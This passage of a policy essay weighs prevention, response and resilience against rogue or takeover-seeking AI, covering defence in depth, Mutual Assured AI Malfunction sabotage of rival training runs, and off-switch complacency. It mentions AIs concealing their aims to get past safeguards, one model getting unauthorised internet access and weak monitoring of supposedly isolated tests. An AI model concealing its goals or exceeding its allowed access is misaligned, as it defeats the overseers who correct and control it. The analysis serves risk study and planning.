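Others would spread their effort across several measures because they expect any single one to fail sometimes. Bengio and colleagues call this defence in depth. A company might train a model carefully, test it, restrict its access, monitor it and prepare to shut it down. Advocates of a halt can object that an AI might get past all of these with one skill, such as concealing its aims.

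Prevention also affects how well response works, because responders face only the AIs that prevention missed. Suppose that nine of ten dangerous AIs are clumsy and one is skilled, and that response stops 90 per cent of clumsy AIs and 10 per cent of skilled ones. On average, it fails to stop 1.8 of the ten. If better testing catches all nine clumsy AIs before they get loose, response faces only the skilled one, and the average falls to 0.9. Testing removes nine-tenths of the dangerous AIs but only halves the number that response fails to stop, because response would have stopped most of the clumsy ones anyway. The success rate of response also drops from 82 per cent to 10, even though responders are as capable as before. Planners should therefore judge response by how well it works against the AIs most likely to reach it.

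A third group would start with resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race to advanced AI or slow it. The aim is for the country to avoid disaster however the technology develops. The idea comes from the Cold War, when developments in strategy made the nuclear rivalry more stable. The strategy mainly addresses conflict between states, so it applies only partly to a rogue AI. It would also do little to lower *p*, since it would not change the pace of development.

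*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* argues that if society could stop a superintelligence when it tried to do harm, it would be protected both from a misaligned AI and from a well-aligned one used by a criminal, a hostile state or a single company bent on taking over. Alignment research can't protect against both, because an aligned AI may obey someone who wants to do harm. The benefit would be large, but the protections would take years to build. Prevention could provide that time, so even people who put resilience first have a reason to want slower AI progress.

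### Sabotage before an AI gets loose

In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed another form of prevention, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They expect a state that sees a rival trying to gain dominance through AI to sabotage the project, with cyberattacks on the training run or, if those fail, missile strikes on the data centre. Because every major power could do this, each would hesitate to seek dominance. They combine this deterrence with efforts to track chips and protect model weights.

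The methods resemble the responses that work badly against an AI that has spread, but a state would use them earlier, while the AI is still on known machines (case A) and perhaps only half trained. A strike could then destroy the only copy. The state could also start with something much less violent than a missile, such as corrupting the training data.

Before sabotaging a rival's AI project, a state would have to know that the project had become dangerous. METR could not publish most of what it learned about a company that had invited it in, and spies would have less information than METR did. An attack based on a false alarm could start a war between nuclear powers, and a state that expected sabotage might hide its project or spread it over many sites. The threat of sabotage would also do little to prevent accidents. It may deter a government that wants to dominate the world, but a company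 that believes its model is safe doesn't think it is doing anything to warrant sabotage.

### Belief in an off switch

If people believe they can switch a rogue AI off, they may take less trouble to prevent one. The harm from this depends on whether the switch works. Suppose the chance that a rogue AI arises, *p*, is 10 per cent, and a new switch raises the chance of stopping it, *r*, from 10 per cent to 30. Complacency would have to push *p* up to nearly 13 per cent to cancel the benefit. If the switch doesn't work and *r* stays at 10 per cent, any complacency makes people worse off.

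No study seems to have measured this effect for AI. The July incident is consistent with it, since OpenAI did not use its best monitoring on tests it thought were isolated, but nobody has shown that trust in the isolation was the reason. Evidence from other fields is mixed. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found no significant sign of this in their 2003 study of American seat-belt laws.

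The opposite worry is that people who think a response would fail will not prepare for one. Vermeer and Heitzenrater wrote partly to counter such fatalism, but they don't measure its effects either. The closest research is on health campaigns. In 2000, Kim Witte and Mike Allen pooled many studies and found that frightening messages changed behaviour most when people also believed they could do something effective. Without this belief, people tended to become defensive. Voters who are told that AI is deadly and unstoppable might well lose interest.

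Officials may react differently, because planning for bad outcomes is part of their job. Smith and colleagues report that players in the Robot Insurgency exercise still wanted a response plan, though many doubted that a response could succeed. Alarm can also encourage prevention. Amodei cited the Hugging Face attack as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down, and OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after one of them got unauthorised access to the internet.
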